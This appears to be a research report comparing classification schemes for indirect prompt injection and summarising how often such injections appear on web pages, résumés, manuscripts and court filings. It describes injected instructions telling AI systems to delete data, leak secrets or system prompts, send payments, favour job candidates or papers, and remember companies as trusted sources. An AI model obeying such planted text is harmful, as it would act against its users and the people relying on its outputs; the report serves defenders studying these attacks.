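Unit 42's March 2026 scheme classifies an attempt by the attacker's intent, the delivery method, and the jailbreak method, meaning how the wording gets past safeguards. An attacker may deliver the prompt by hiding it visually, placing it inside markup, assembling it with a script, adding it to a web address, or writing it in plain visible text. Each intent has a fixed place on a four-level severity scale.

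| Severity | Unit 42's definition, in brief | Examples of intents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Disrupts the AI's work without lasting harm | Irrelevant output, benign anti-scraping, very long output |
| Medium | Steers the AI's judgement in non-financial matters | Hiring manipulation, one-sided reviews, making an assistant refuse a page |
| High | Seeks direct financial gain or delivers scams and phishing | Getting a scam past a moderator, promoting a phishing site, unauthorised payments |
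| Critical | Attacks infrastructure, the model's integrity or data privacy on a broad scale | Deleting data, leaking secrets or system prompts, crashing the host |

The scheme has no separate entry for the target, although the intent often implies one. Its labels for persuasion are also less informative than they look. All twelve cases that Unit 42 describes in detail carry the label "social engineering", so the label doesn't distinguish a fake compliance notice from a bare order to print one word five million times.

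Khodayari and colleagues derived their categories from the injections they found, because they thought an existing list might miss some purposes. Three of their six objectives are offensive: system disruption, reputation manipulation and data exfiltration (getting information out of a system). The two defensive objectives are data protection, which covers notices against reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and AI bot identification, which covers text meant to make a bot reveal itself, for instance by including a set phrase in a job application. The sixth, generic content override, covers text that clearly tries to replace the system's task but whose purpose the researchers could not determine. They call this class "underspecified".

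They labelled targets separately, using five kinds of system: data scrapers, search engines, customer-support agents, hiring screeners and agents that carry out tasks. Another eight labels describe the method of persuasion. These distinguish a plain order to override instructions from pressure through urgency or authority, while Unit 42's "social engineering" category covers both.

The two schemes classify the same attempts very differently. Khodayari and colleagues put a request for random numbers and a command to delete a database under the same objective, system disruption, and separate them only by subclass. Unit 42's scheme puts them at opposite ends of its severity scale.

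Google sorted most of its finds into six categories: harmless prank, helpful guidance, search engine optimisation, deterring AI agents, exfiltration and destruction. It calls only the last two malicious. The list is easy to understand, but it mixes motives, such as "prank", with effects, such as "destruction", so a deletion command posted as a joke fits both categories. Google put such commands under destruction, even though it thought most of the malicious finds came from individual website authors running experiments or pranks.

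The security researcher Thomas Roccia designed his categories for a different purpose. An indicator of prompt compromise (IoPC) is a prompt, or a pattern in one, that defenders can treat as a trace of an attack. As Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises them, Roccia's four categories are:

- prompt manipulation, such as injections, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in comments
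- abuse of legitimate functions, such as having a model write malicious code
- suspicious patterns, such as reused templates or disguised characters
- abnormal outputs, such as a leaked system prompt.

The IoPC categories suit a company searching its own chat logs better than a survey of web pages. Nobody can label a page "abnormal outputs" without seeing what a model did after reading it. Another category, abuse of legitimate functions, often doesn't involve an attack on an AI system, since a criminal who asks a chatbot for malware is using it as a tool. The security company Sophos mainly distinguishes malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI. The IoPC categories cover both, so a count of IoPCs may include much that is not prompt injection.

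The categories also overlap. A template hidden in an HTML comment counts as both prompt manipulation and a suspicious pattern. This overlap matters little if a record can hold several labels, and some tools already use the categories this way. Filigran's *PromptIntel* connector imports prompts from a shared database of the same name. It adds labels for threat types and other tags to the four categories.

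### Adding MITRE ATLAS labels

The MITRE ATLAS threat catalogue lists attackers' goals (tactics) and ways of pursuing them (techniques). It gives each a number that other organisations can search for. Its labels can supplement any of the four schemes.

MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in a related MITRE catalogue, lists the main technique as AML.T0051, which has three sub-techniques. *Direct* (AML.T0051.000) and *Indirect* (AML.T0051.001) have their usual meanings, so "indirect" is the natural label for nearly everything in a web survey. *Triggered* (AML.T0051.002) is for prompts set off by a user's action or another event in the victim's environment.

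An attempt can be both indirect and triggered, because "indirect" describes the channel it arrives through and "triggered" describes what activates it. For example, an email may contain instructions that stay in a mailbox until its owner asks an assistant to search for something. A collector who has only an archived web page knows the channel but not what would activate the attack, and should classify it only as indirect.

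A label that fits nearly every attempt found on the web does not help to sort them, so it is often useful to add a second technique as a label. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS catalogue, lists LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), which suits disguised text. Zenity, a security company that has contributed to ATLAS, describes Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which a prompt makes an agent send data out through one of its own tools, such as email.

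If a web page tells agents to email their files to a stranger, the collector has seen only a request for exfiltration. Applying the exfiltration label without comment would make the record look like a report of a theft. It is sensible to mark each technique as "requested" or "observed", though ATLAS does not prescribe this.

dogesec, which makes threat-intelligence software, has published a proposal for combining the schemes. It uses Roccia's four categories to describe how a prompt behaves, and ATLAS techniques to describe what the adversary is trying to do. It also keeps the prompt, which is a fact, apart from the judgement of its intent, which analysts may revise when they learn more. The same separation would improve any of the other schemes.

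Labels should come from the current catalogue, which changes often. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project and a move to monthly releases. Copies on other sites can be out of date, so the best place to check is MITRE ATLAS's own data file, because it shows when MITRE last modified each entry. Recording the release next to the label lets a later reader look up what the label meant at the time.

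ATLAS also lets users filter techniques by maturity, which helps them distinguish emerging threats from established ones. PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* page lists the maturity of indirect injection as "demonstrated". This level describes the technique in general, so it can't be used to judge how dangerous or successful a particular lure is.

### Three cases on which the schemes disagree

Google found a page with an instruction for AI systems to add relevant context when summarising it. A second case is an HTTP header with a notice not to train on the site's content. The third is an academic paper with a hidden request for an AI reviewer to give a positive review. Unit 42 mentions this case among the real ones known before its own finds.

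The table shows the category for each case. Google classified the request to add context, and Khodayari and colleagues classified a training notice. The other classifications are this report's, based on the published definitions.

| Scheme | Request to add context | "Do not train" header | Hidden request for a positive peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | No matching intent; low or medium severity | Benign anti-scraping; low severity | Review manipulation; medium severity |
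| Khodayari and colleagues | No matching objective; perhaps generic content override | Data protection (copyright) | Reputation manipulation (positive review) |
| Google | Helpful guidance | Deterring AI agents | No matching category; search engine optimisation is closest |
| Roccia's IoPC | Prompt manipulation | Prompt manipulation, at a stretch | Prompt manipulation; perhaps suspicious patterns |
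| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect, if the author counts as an adversary | Indirect, if the publisher counts as an adversary | Indirect, plus prompt obfuscation |

Google considers the request to add context benign because it doesn't try to stop the summary and is meant to help readers. Unit 42 has no label for a helpful injection. Two careful coders could easily choose different Unit 42 levels, because the low level covers non-malicious intent, which fits the author's motive, and the medium level covers attempts to make an AI produce a preferred output, which fits the request.

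A small edit to the text could also change how an attempt is classified. Google notes that the same kind of instruction would be malicious if it added misinformation or tried to send the user to another site. A label should therefore apply to the captured text, recorded with its date, rather than to the website.

The training notice is a doubtful case even among defensive texts, because it is addressed to whoever assembles training data. A crawler that saves pages without using a language model cannot obey it unless a programmer has written a rule for doing so. An agent that fetches the page to answer a question isn't training on anything, so it can comply and still answer. A survey can reasonably count such notices, but a company that counts attacks on its own assistant has good reason to leave them out.

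Unit 42 rates benign anti-scraping as low but "AI access restriction", which means making an assistant refuse to process a page, as medium. Changing a notice from "do not train on this" to "refuse to summarise this" may therefore raise its rating, even though the publisher is protecting the same article for the same reason. The notice, which is sent in an HTTP header, also fits none of Unit 42's delivery methods, which embed text in a page or its address.

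ATLAS fits both of these cases badly. All its definitions of prompt injection begin with an adversary, and a publisher protecting an article is hardly an adversary. A collector could leave out the ATLAS label for defensive and helpful text, or use it to describe only the mechanism and add a separate label for the purpose. The second option keeps the records searchable, but anyone who later counts the ATLAS labels must remember to exclude the publishers.

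The peer-review request causes the least disagreement, since it counts as manipulation in every scheme that has a place for it. Its seriousness is less clear. Unit 42 mentions such papers among earlier cases that were mostly "low-impact or anecdotal", yet its own scale rates review manipulation as medium. If a conference relied on an AI reviewer to decide which papers to reject, the request would resemble an attempt to get past a moderator, which Unit 42 rates as high when the content is a scam. AI peer reviewers are also missing from Khodayari and colleagues' list of five kinds of target system. Hiring screeners are the closest match because they also rank people's work, but "other: peer review" would be more accurate.

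### Severity without knowing the target

Unit 42 openly bases severity on intent because defenders have limited visibility into which techniques succeed. This lets an analyst rate a lure on the day it is discovered, without waiting to learn which agents have read it.

The weakness is that a request does no harm unless the system that reads it can carry it out. One of Unit 42's critical cases is a short HTML comment telling the AI system to delete its database. A tool that only summarises pages has no way to run that command. Unit 42 says the command could cause data loss if a privileged agent executed it. Google found a similar command to delete all the files on a user's machine and considered it unlikely to succeed.

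Hiring manipulation is rated only medium, but it is much easier to carry out than the request rated critical. A screening model needs no special access to call a candidate extremely qualified, because writing assessments is its job. The medium-rated request could therefore cause harm more often in practice, which a severity rating based on intent does not take into account.

It can also exaggerate modest cases. Unit 42 rates one injection as critical because it asks for sensitive information, in this case a company's contact data. The text is visible in the copyright notice in a personal website's footer. The rating follows from the scheme, but few security teams would deal with that page before a hidden payment instruction, which Unit 42 rates lower, as high.

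There is still a case for rating attempts by intent, because a web page is open to every system that visits it. A command that is useless against a summariser may later reach an agent with access to files, and developers keep giving agents more tools. Read this way, Unit 42's rating describes the worst result if a system with the necessary access obeyed the command. That is useful to a company deciding which pages to block for all its customers, but it is a poor guide to the probable harm.

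A record can separate the two by stating the requested effect, the access a system would need to produce it, and whether the intended target is known to have that access. For the database comment, the entries would be "delete data", "database or command-line access" and "unknown". For the hiring page, they would be "favourable assessment", "text output only" and "yes, if a screener reads the page". This is a recommendation, not an established practice. These entries let each organisation rate severity for its own systems, so a company whose agents cannot make payments can rank payment requests lower than a bank would.

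HiddenLayer, another security company, takes a similar approach in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The taxonomy categorises the behaviour a prompt is meant to cause, but whether that behaviour breaks a rule depends on the system, its use and its owner's policy.

### Agreement between coders

Labels also depend on the coders, the people who assign them. Khodayari and colleagues found a text that asks an agent to fetch a web address and include its own model name and the answer to a sum. They give it as an example of AI bot identification, a defensive objective. Another coder could label the same text data exfiltration, because it makes the agent send information about itself to a stranger.

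Some texts have two purposes. Another of the paper's examples forbids the use of a page for AI training and then tells the system to delete itself. The paper lists it under data protection, but the order to self-delete is disruptive whatever the author wanted to protect. Multi-label coding, which allows several labels for one text, lets a coder apply both.

Allowing several labels per injection makes totals harder to read. The six objectives have 20,249 labels across 15,387 injections, or about 1.3 per injection. Data protection makes up 27% of the injections but 20% of the labels, so a report has to state whether it is counting injections or labels. Severity also needs a rule for attempts with more than one intent, and taking the highest level is a sensible default. Unit 42 gave the hiring page two intents, one low and one medium, and rated the page medium.

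To make the work manageable, Khodayari and colleagues used a program to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then group texts with similar numbers. Two researchers independently reviewed the groups and assigned each group one or more labels for objective and target, changing the categories as new patterns appeared. To check the labels, they reviewed 200 samples from each reviewer's share a second time and discussed disagreements, as they had when checking the injections themselves.

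This is a sound procedure, but the paper doesn't say how often the reviewers disagreed before their discussion. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 200 texts is defensive, and they agree on 180, or 90%. If each calls a fifth of the texts defensive, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With multi-label coding, researchers can calculate kappa for each label to find the definitions that coders apply inconsistently. This requires keeping both coders' original answers, because the agreed label doesn't show whether they disagreed.

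Random checks are of little use for rare labels. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 cases of data exfiltration, so a random sample of 400 texts from the whole collection would contain, on average, about a third of one case. These are also among the cases where a wrong label matters most. Two coders could quickly review every text that either of them, or a keyword search, had marked as possible data exfiltration.

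Software can suggest labels, but people need to check them. Khodayari and colleagues wrote a one-sentence description of each persuasion technique and used a language model to estimate the probability that a text implied it. They accepted labels with a probability above 0.7 and then reviewed them by hand. The reviewers confirmed all 360 templates flagged for orders to override instructions, but only 185 of the 289 flagged for jailbreak language, which takes more interpretation to identify.

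Coders need a way to record that they don't know. Without one, they will tend to guess, and readers of the resulting table can't tell a guess from a finding. Khodayari and colleagues' class "generic content override" lets coders record that they don't know the objective. Their summary of targets is less clear, because they tick all five kinds of system for that class. A reader can't tell whether different texts addressed different systems or the coders could not identify the target.

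Three separate entries would avoid this. Coders would use "unknown" when the evidence doesn't settle the question, "other" when the answer is clear but the scheme has no label for it, and "none" when they looked and found nothing, as with a text that nobody tried to hide. The target of the peer-review request is "other", and the target of a bare order to ignore earlier instructions is "unknown". The scheme needs a new category if similar cases keep being marked "other", and coders need more evidence, such as the rest of the page, if similar cases keep being marked "unknown".

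## What have the collections found so far?

On the public web, prompt injections with familiar wording are rare, repetitive and mostly invisible to visitors. Most are meant to spoil an AI system's output or keep the system from using a site's content, and very few are meant to obtain secrets or money. Findings from other settings differ. In a sample of nearly 200,000 résumés, about one in a hundred contained hidden text meant to sway screening software, although hardly any of that text was an instruction. The collectors searched differently and counted different things, which explains several of the apparent disagreements between them.

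### How common injections are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common injections are on the web. They searched part of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages belonging to 285 hosts. Injections therefore appeared at about 8 in every million addresses and on about 11 in every million hosts.

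The overall total is higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, which cannot be used to estimate a rate. Dividing all 2,042 hosts by the archive's 24.8 million would give 82 per million, about seven times the rate in the archive alone.

Counting pages can overstate how many separate decisions were made to place an injection, because one operator's header may appear on thousands of pages. Counting hosts can understate the number. Each advertisement on a job board may come from a different employer, but the whole board counts as one host. In the archive, 2,058 pages with injections in contributed material of this kind were on only 25 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues therefore prefer host counts for text from a site's operator, and add page counts for text from outside contributors.

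Neither count measures how often AI systems encounter injections, because some pages get far more visits than others. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and a concentration of injections between ranks 100,000 and 1 million, so an agent that mostly reads well-known sites should encounter fewer injections than the averages suggest. But sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had elevated rates even in some of the higher ranks. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

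### What the injections ask for

The table shows the objectives that Khodayari and colleagues assigned to the full collection of 15,387 injections. One injection can have several objectives, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Objective | Injections | Share of injections | Hosts | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System disruption | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 | 91% |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 | 88% |
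| AI bot identification | 3,096 | 20% | 245 | 12% |
| Generic content override | 2,632 | 17% | 121 | 6% |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 | 7% |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5% |

System disruption ranks first by either measure, but it is usually less dangerous than its name suggests. About 95% of these cases contain instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers or an endlessly repeated phrase. Only 157 cases, on 24 hosts, contain something like a command to delete files or database tables.

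Disruption and data protection also overlap heavily. The two classes' host counts add up to 3,659, but the whole collection has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must appear in both. The overlap makes sense because a site owner who doesn't want a scraper to copy a biography can tell it to return nonsense instead. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it was probably meant to protect a site.

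Counting hosts instead of injections can reverse a ranking. Within reputation manipulation, 542 injections are instructions for an AI system to cite a particular source, and 502 are instructions to give a positive review. The citation injections come from only 2 hosts, while the review injections come from 85. Almost all the citation cases are the same text repeated on one site.

Attempts to steal data are rare. Four of the 13 cases target secrets such as access keys, and the rest target a system prompt. The exact total means little, because one operator could more than double it by copying such a text across 20 pages.

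### A few templates, copied many times

Khodayari and colleagues measured repetition by replacing numbers and random strings with placeholders, then grouping texts that shared most of their remaining words into templates. An instruction to tell a story about a tiger and one to tell a story about a unicorn would count as the same template. They found 363 templates, 144 of which appeared only once.

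Some of the most common templates are common on very few sites:

| What the template asks for | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return some random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given subject | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to another site | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Return a fixed phrase without end | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |

The story template accounts for more injections than the fixed-phrase template, but the fixed-phrase template appears on about 500 times as many hosts. Five of the ten most common templates, including the story and redirection templates, appear on at most six hosts in total. Together these five account for 4,274 injections, or 28% of the collection, so a few site operators could noticeably change the totals by changing what they publish.

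Counting hosts doesn't remove the problem, because the fixed-phrase template alone appears on half of the 2,042 hosts. The shares of hosts in the earlier table therefore depend a good deal on how the coders labelled this one text. Khodayari and colleagues found a custom header named X-LLM 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts. These counts almost match the template's, so the template is probably the text in that header. It could be a default setting in some software or the work of one operator with many servers. Most of these hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan, since the archive has only 285 hosts with any injection.

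The repetition helps defenders, since a filter that recognises the 54 most common templates would catch 95% of this collection. It would probably catch a smaller share of the injections on the web, because a search for known phrases is more likely to find texts that people copy and misses unusual ones. There are probably more rare wordings than the 144 found here.

### What visitors can see

Khodayari and colleagues report that about 87% of the injections are invisible to people. Most of the invisible ones (10,779) are in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata. Of those, 1,996 are in structured data, mostly the machine-readable descriptions that websites provide for search engines.

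The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 injections hidden and 236 visible. Another 1,583 were gone, and 86 were on pages that they could not load. The confirmed visible cases make up 1.5% of the collection, and nobody checked how the vanished ones had looked, so the 87% does not mean that the other 13% are visible.

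The most common hiding method was low contrast between text and background. Using their broad definition, the researchers recorded it in 2,397 injections. But many of the texts combine several methods, such as tiny type and another element placed on top, so low contrast alone may be what hides the text in only some of these cases.

In Unit 42's telemetry, by contrast, visible plain text is the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Part of the gap comes from headers, which Unit 42's scheme does not cover. Excluding everything a browser doesn't display raises the survey's visible share only to 8%, or 236 of the 2,939 injections whose appearance the researchers could check. The two teams also define "visible" differently, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. A security company's customers may also encounter different pages.

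### How old the injections are, and whether they are increasing

Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to see whether the injections were already there.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (66%) |

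About two-thirds of the archived pages already had an injection a year earlier, so these texts did not all appear in a sudden wave. But the figures don't show how long a typical injection lasts, because the researchers started with pages that still had one in October 2025 and looked backwards. An injection added in January and removed in March could not appear in the table.

The check in January 2026 looked forwards and found that injections were less persistent. About a third of those in ordinary page elements were missing after about three months, sometimes because a job listing had closed. The two checks also cover different material, because the backward check includes headers, which an operator can set once and forget. Measuring lifetimes properly would require rechecking every injection found in one month at regular intervals.

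The table can't show growth either, because its 8,620 pages leave out any that lost an injection during the year, and there could have been thousands. All 8,620 had an injection at the end of the year and 5,672 of them had one at the start, which would mean an increase of about half only if no pages had lost one.

Google has the only direct comparison over time on the web. It scanned several versions of the archive and found 32% more cases in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. Using the same method each time is a strength, but Google did not publish the number of cases, which is needed to interpret the increase. A rise from 25 to 33 cases is 32%, and so is a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. If cases appeared independently, chance alone would typically move the difference between two such months by about 8 in the first example and about 76 in the second, so chance could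 easily explain the first rise but not the second.

Copied templates make chance variation even larger, since one operator can add hundreds of cases in a day. The count also depends on the size of the archive, which Google says is between 2 and 3 billion pages in each monthly version. A larger version would contain more injections even at the same rate, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. The increase is plausible, but a count of hosts and the number of pages scanned each month would make it much more convincing.

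### What security companies chose to describe

Unit 42 describes individual attacks in more detail than the web survey does, and the attacks are more alarming. Besides the scam advertisement aimed at an AI reviewer, it presents twelve cases. It rates three as critical, five as high, two as medium and two as low. Four of the twelve try to make an agent spend money, through a subscription, a donation, the purchase of a pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer.

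Payment fraud makes up a third of the twelve cases but a much smaller share of Unit 42's telemetry. The most common intents there are irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unauthorised transactions are not in the top three, so their share is at most 9.5%. An article can reasonably favour unusual cases, but that makes these twelve a poor sample of the attacks in the telemetry.

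Unit 42 does not give the number of pages or injections behind its telemetry percentages, and it is unclear whether a page with several injections counts once or several times. If each injection counts separately and the collection has 250 of them, the 24 in the scam advertisement would account for the whole 9.5% for content moderation.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten sites. On five of them, an agent with the right access could do real damage by following the injected instructions. Two of these instructions are to send money, one is to hand over an access key, one is to delete a directory and one is to go to a site's administration page. The instructions on the other five sites mainly affect what the AI system writes. One is to refuse to discuss the page on copyright grounds and offer a poem about corn, and another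 is to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows.

Some of the same wording appears on several domains, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tooling. It might be, but people also copy jokes and scraper defences from one another, and the web survey shows that copying is common. Help Net Security's coverage of the Forcepoint and Google reports notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. One of the more elaborate texts in Google's report promoted a business and seemed to come from an automated tool for search engine optimisation.

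The companies draw different conclusions, but their evidence is compatible. Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, says attackers are actively weaponising indirect injection, whereas Google describes experiments of limited sophistication. Some pages do try to take money from an agent's owner, but they are a small minority of the pages that contain injections. The companies also have different commercial interests. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell products that block pages containing injections, and recommend those products in the same articles that report their findings, while Google sells AI systems that people need to trust.

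Adding the companies' finds to the survey's total would count some of them twice. The page with the $5,000 request appears in both the Unit 42 and Forcepoint articles. An order to print one word five million times appears in Unit 42's article and among Khodayari and colleagues' examples. A third overlap may be a site Forcepoint found, which contains instructions for AI systems to send users to the site's own address and then stop. Khodayari and colleagues found a similar redirection template on a single host, but outsiders can't check whether it is the same site because their public dataset leaves out the domains.

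### Why almost every case in the web survey is an override

Khodayari and colleagues found that 15,309 of their 15,387 injections (more than 99%) try to override the system's earlier instructions. They conclude that the people who write them replace the system's task directly instead of using subtle persuasion, and they advise developers to focus first on detecting and resisting overrides.

The search made this result very likely, because orders to ignore earlier instructions were one of the main patterns in the phrase list. An injection that only asked an assistant to prefer one brand would probably not have matched. The researchers acknowledge that their findings describe the collection and do not rule out subtler methods elsewhere. Google and Forcepoint searched for similar phrases, so similar findings from them do not independently confirm this one.

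Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes one kind of injection that such a search would probably miss. Many websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. An assistant with a memory feature may store this instruction, which can then affect its later answers on the same subject.

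The text of these requests arrives where the user's own words would go and asks for something that users may legitimately ask for, so it doesn't need to override anything. Visitors can see the full request by checking the link before clicking, but few do.

Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a ready-made software package that its promoters advertise as a way to build a presence in AI memory. By contrast, the web survey found demands for citation on only two hosts. Companies appear to want AI systems to cite them, but many ask in a form that the survey's phrases don't cover.

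Microsoft did not report how many links it examined, so a rate can't be calculated. It counted distinct requests, each of which could have appeared in one email or in a million. Khodayari and colleagues counted every copy, so their 15,387 is not comparable with Microsoft's 50.

The article also says every request contained a command to remember something or to treat a source as trusted. The search queries that Microsoft published for other security teams match such words. If its own researchers found the 50 requests in a similar way, this result is as predictable as the 99%.

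### Résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a search that ignores wording and got a different result. It examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and covered 17 months. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems and covered six and a half years.

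The researchers used two detectors to look for text that software could extract from a file but a person could not see, whether or not it contained an instruction. The first picked out tiny, camouflaged or barely printed text, then used a language model to classify the passage as deliberate manipulation or an accident of formatting. The second used a model to find differences between an image of the page and the extracted text.

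About 1% of the résumés, or roughly 2,000, contained hidden text that the researchers judged to be an injection. More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instruction. They were mostly lists of skills or invented experience, in type that matched the background. So at most about one résumé in a thousand contained a hidden, explicit instruction to an AI system.

Whether the rest count as prompt injection depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues include them because the applicant is secretly feeding the system text to change its decision. Under a definition that requires an instruction, they are closer to keyword stuffing, and some may have been intended for software that only matches keywords. Only the résumés that contain instructions are comparable with the web survey's results. The full 1% is more than a thousand times the survey's rate of 8 pages per million, but most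 of that 1% is a different kind of text.

Applicants may have good reason to prefer false qualifications over instructions. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and work history, then score those fields. *ResumeShield* (2026) explains in its summary of the study that a false qualification can be more reliable than an instruction in such a system. A skill fits into a field and can reach the scoring step, whereas an order to rate the candidate highly may not fit into any field.

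Zhang and colleagues searched only for hidden text, so their total leaves out any applicant who wrote an instruction to AI screeners in normal black type. This selection effect differs from that of the web survey, where Khodayari and colleagues searched by wording and nearly all the finds contain familiar wording. The résumés also come from the products of one company, hireEZ, which has built both detectors into its own systems and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Because the sample is so large, the study still provides the best estimate for any setting outside the web.

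The share of résumés with injections spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number with injections kept growing because hireEZ received more résumés. An employer that reported only the number of injections it caught would therefore miss the decline in the share.

### Manuscripts and court filings

Counts from academic publishing are much smaller and are not given as rates. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with hidden instructions for AI reviewers, one more than the newspaper Nikkei Asia had first reported. The instructions ranged from a plain command for a positive review to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

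The 18 papers came from web searches for typical phrases, such as an order to give a positive review, so the searches could easily have missed prompts that were worded differently. They also miss manuscripts that were never made public in the form reviewers saw. According to the article, authors can include a hidden prompt during peer review, when it is most useful, and remove it before publication. A journal that kept the original submissions could search them for hidden text of any wording, as the résumé study did, and calculate what share contain it.

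More than a year later, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) still cites the same 18 papers as its evidence that such attempts have reached public manuscripts. Authors may not have stopped, since the news coverage gave anyone who wanted to influence an AI reviewer a reason to avoid the phrases that people were searching for. Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without leaving hidden text to find. The review notes that rewriting a paper without changing its scientific content can raise its AI score, by an average of 0.45 points in one set of experiments.

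The evidence from courts is limited to individual cases. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a case in Brazil in which two lawyers put white text on a white background in a petition. The text told the court's AI systems to review the petition without challenging it, regardless of their other instructions. The court found the text and fined both lawyers.

A similar case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, followed in Connecticut. According to the court, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, a motion filed on 24 July 2026 contained tiny white text addressed to any AI model that read it. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, wanted the model to agree with the motion and help reverse the chief clerk's refusal of an earlier request. The court ruled on 6 August, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

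The evidence that this text existed is unusually good. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the outlet's journalists downloaded the documents from the court system's website and found the hidden passages themselves. Later filings by the same plaintiff contained more hidden text, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants scene and a greeting to anyone who could see the text.

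Someone working at the court had noticed the first injection, and the judge said that the court did not use AI to process documents. The Connecticut filing is therefore a clear field observation of an attempted attack, although the court had no such AI system to attack. Cases like these become public because somebody notices the text and a court writes a decision about it, so we can't tell from them how many filings contain hidden instructions that nobody has noticed.

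## How can one tell whether an observed attempt worked?

A lure benefits its author only if an AI system reads the text, acts on it, and has enough access for the action to matter. Anyone who claims that an attack "worked" should therefore specify how far it got. The four steps below are a recommended way of sorting the evidence, not a published standard.

| Step | Evidence that establishes it | Evidence that falls short |
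|---|---|---|
| The text was present | A dated copy of the page, file or message, with its source code and headers | A screenshot or a description |
| An AI system read it | A record of the input the model received | A visit by an AI company's crawler in the site's server log |
| The system complied | The model's output or tool calls, compared with a run without the text | An output that the lure's author would have liked |
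| An outside effect followed | A payment, sent email or published file, with a link back to the AI system's action | A loss at about the same time |

A visit in a server log shows only that some software fetched the page. That software may have stored the page without using a model, or removed the comments and headers before passing the rest to a model. Output that matches an injected instruction may also be a coincidence. If a hiring system praises a candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction to do so, the candidate may just be good. Running the same CV through the system without the hidden line would help show whether the line caused the praise.

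### What a web crawl can establish

A crawl shows only that the text was present. Common Crawl saves pages without asking a model to do anything with them, so it can't show whether any of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed worked. The finds from Google and Forcepoint also show only presence. The people who plant the text may know little more about whether it works. Help Net Security reports that one widely distributed text in Forcepoint's collection looked like a test, possibly to find out which AI systems are vulnerable before trying something more harmful.

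Some authors design lures that produce better evidence. One, mentioned earlier, is text meant to make an agent send the answer to a sum to a web address. If a request with the right answer appears in the author's server log, a model has almost certainly read the text and complied. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that work as traps of this general kind, and another 2,499 meant to make an AI system reveal itself in its answer, for instance by using a set phrase in a job application. An employer who plants such a phrase can count the applications that contain it. Researchers could ask these site owners for their results, which a crawl can't collect.

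A reader could easily mistake the scam advertisement that Unit 42 found for a confirmed success. Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass" in a heading, but claims only that the page's author designed it to bypass a review and, as noted earlier, knows of no confirmed success. To confirm one, an advertising platform would have to produce the text its checker received and the verdict it gave, then run the checker on the same advertisement without the hidden instructions. Finding the advertisement on the platform would not be enough, because the platform might not use an AI checker, or its checker might have approved the advertisement anyway.

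### Cases with evidence beyond presence

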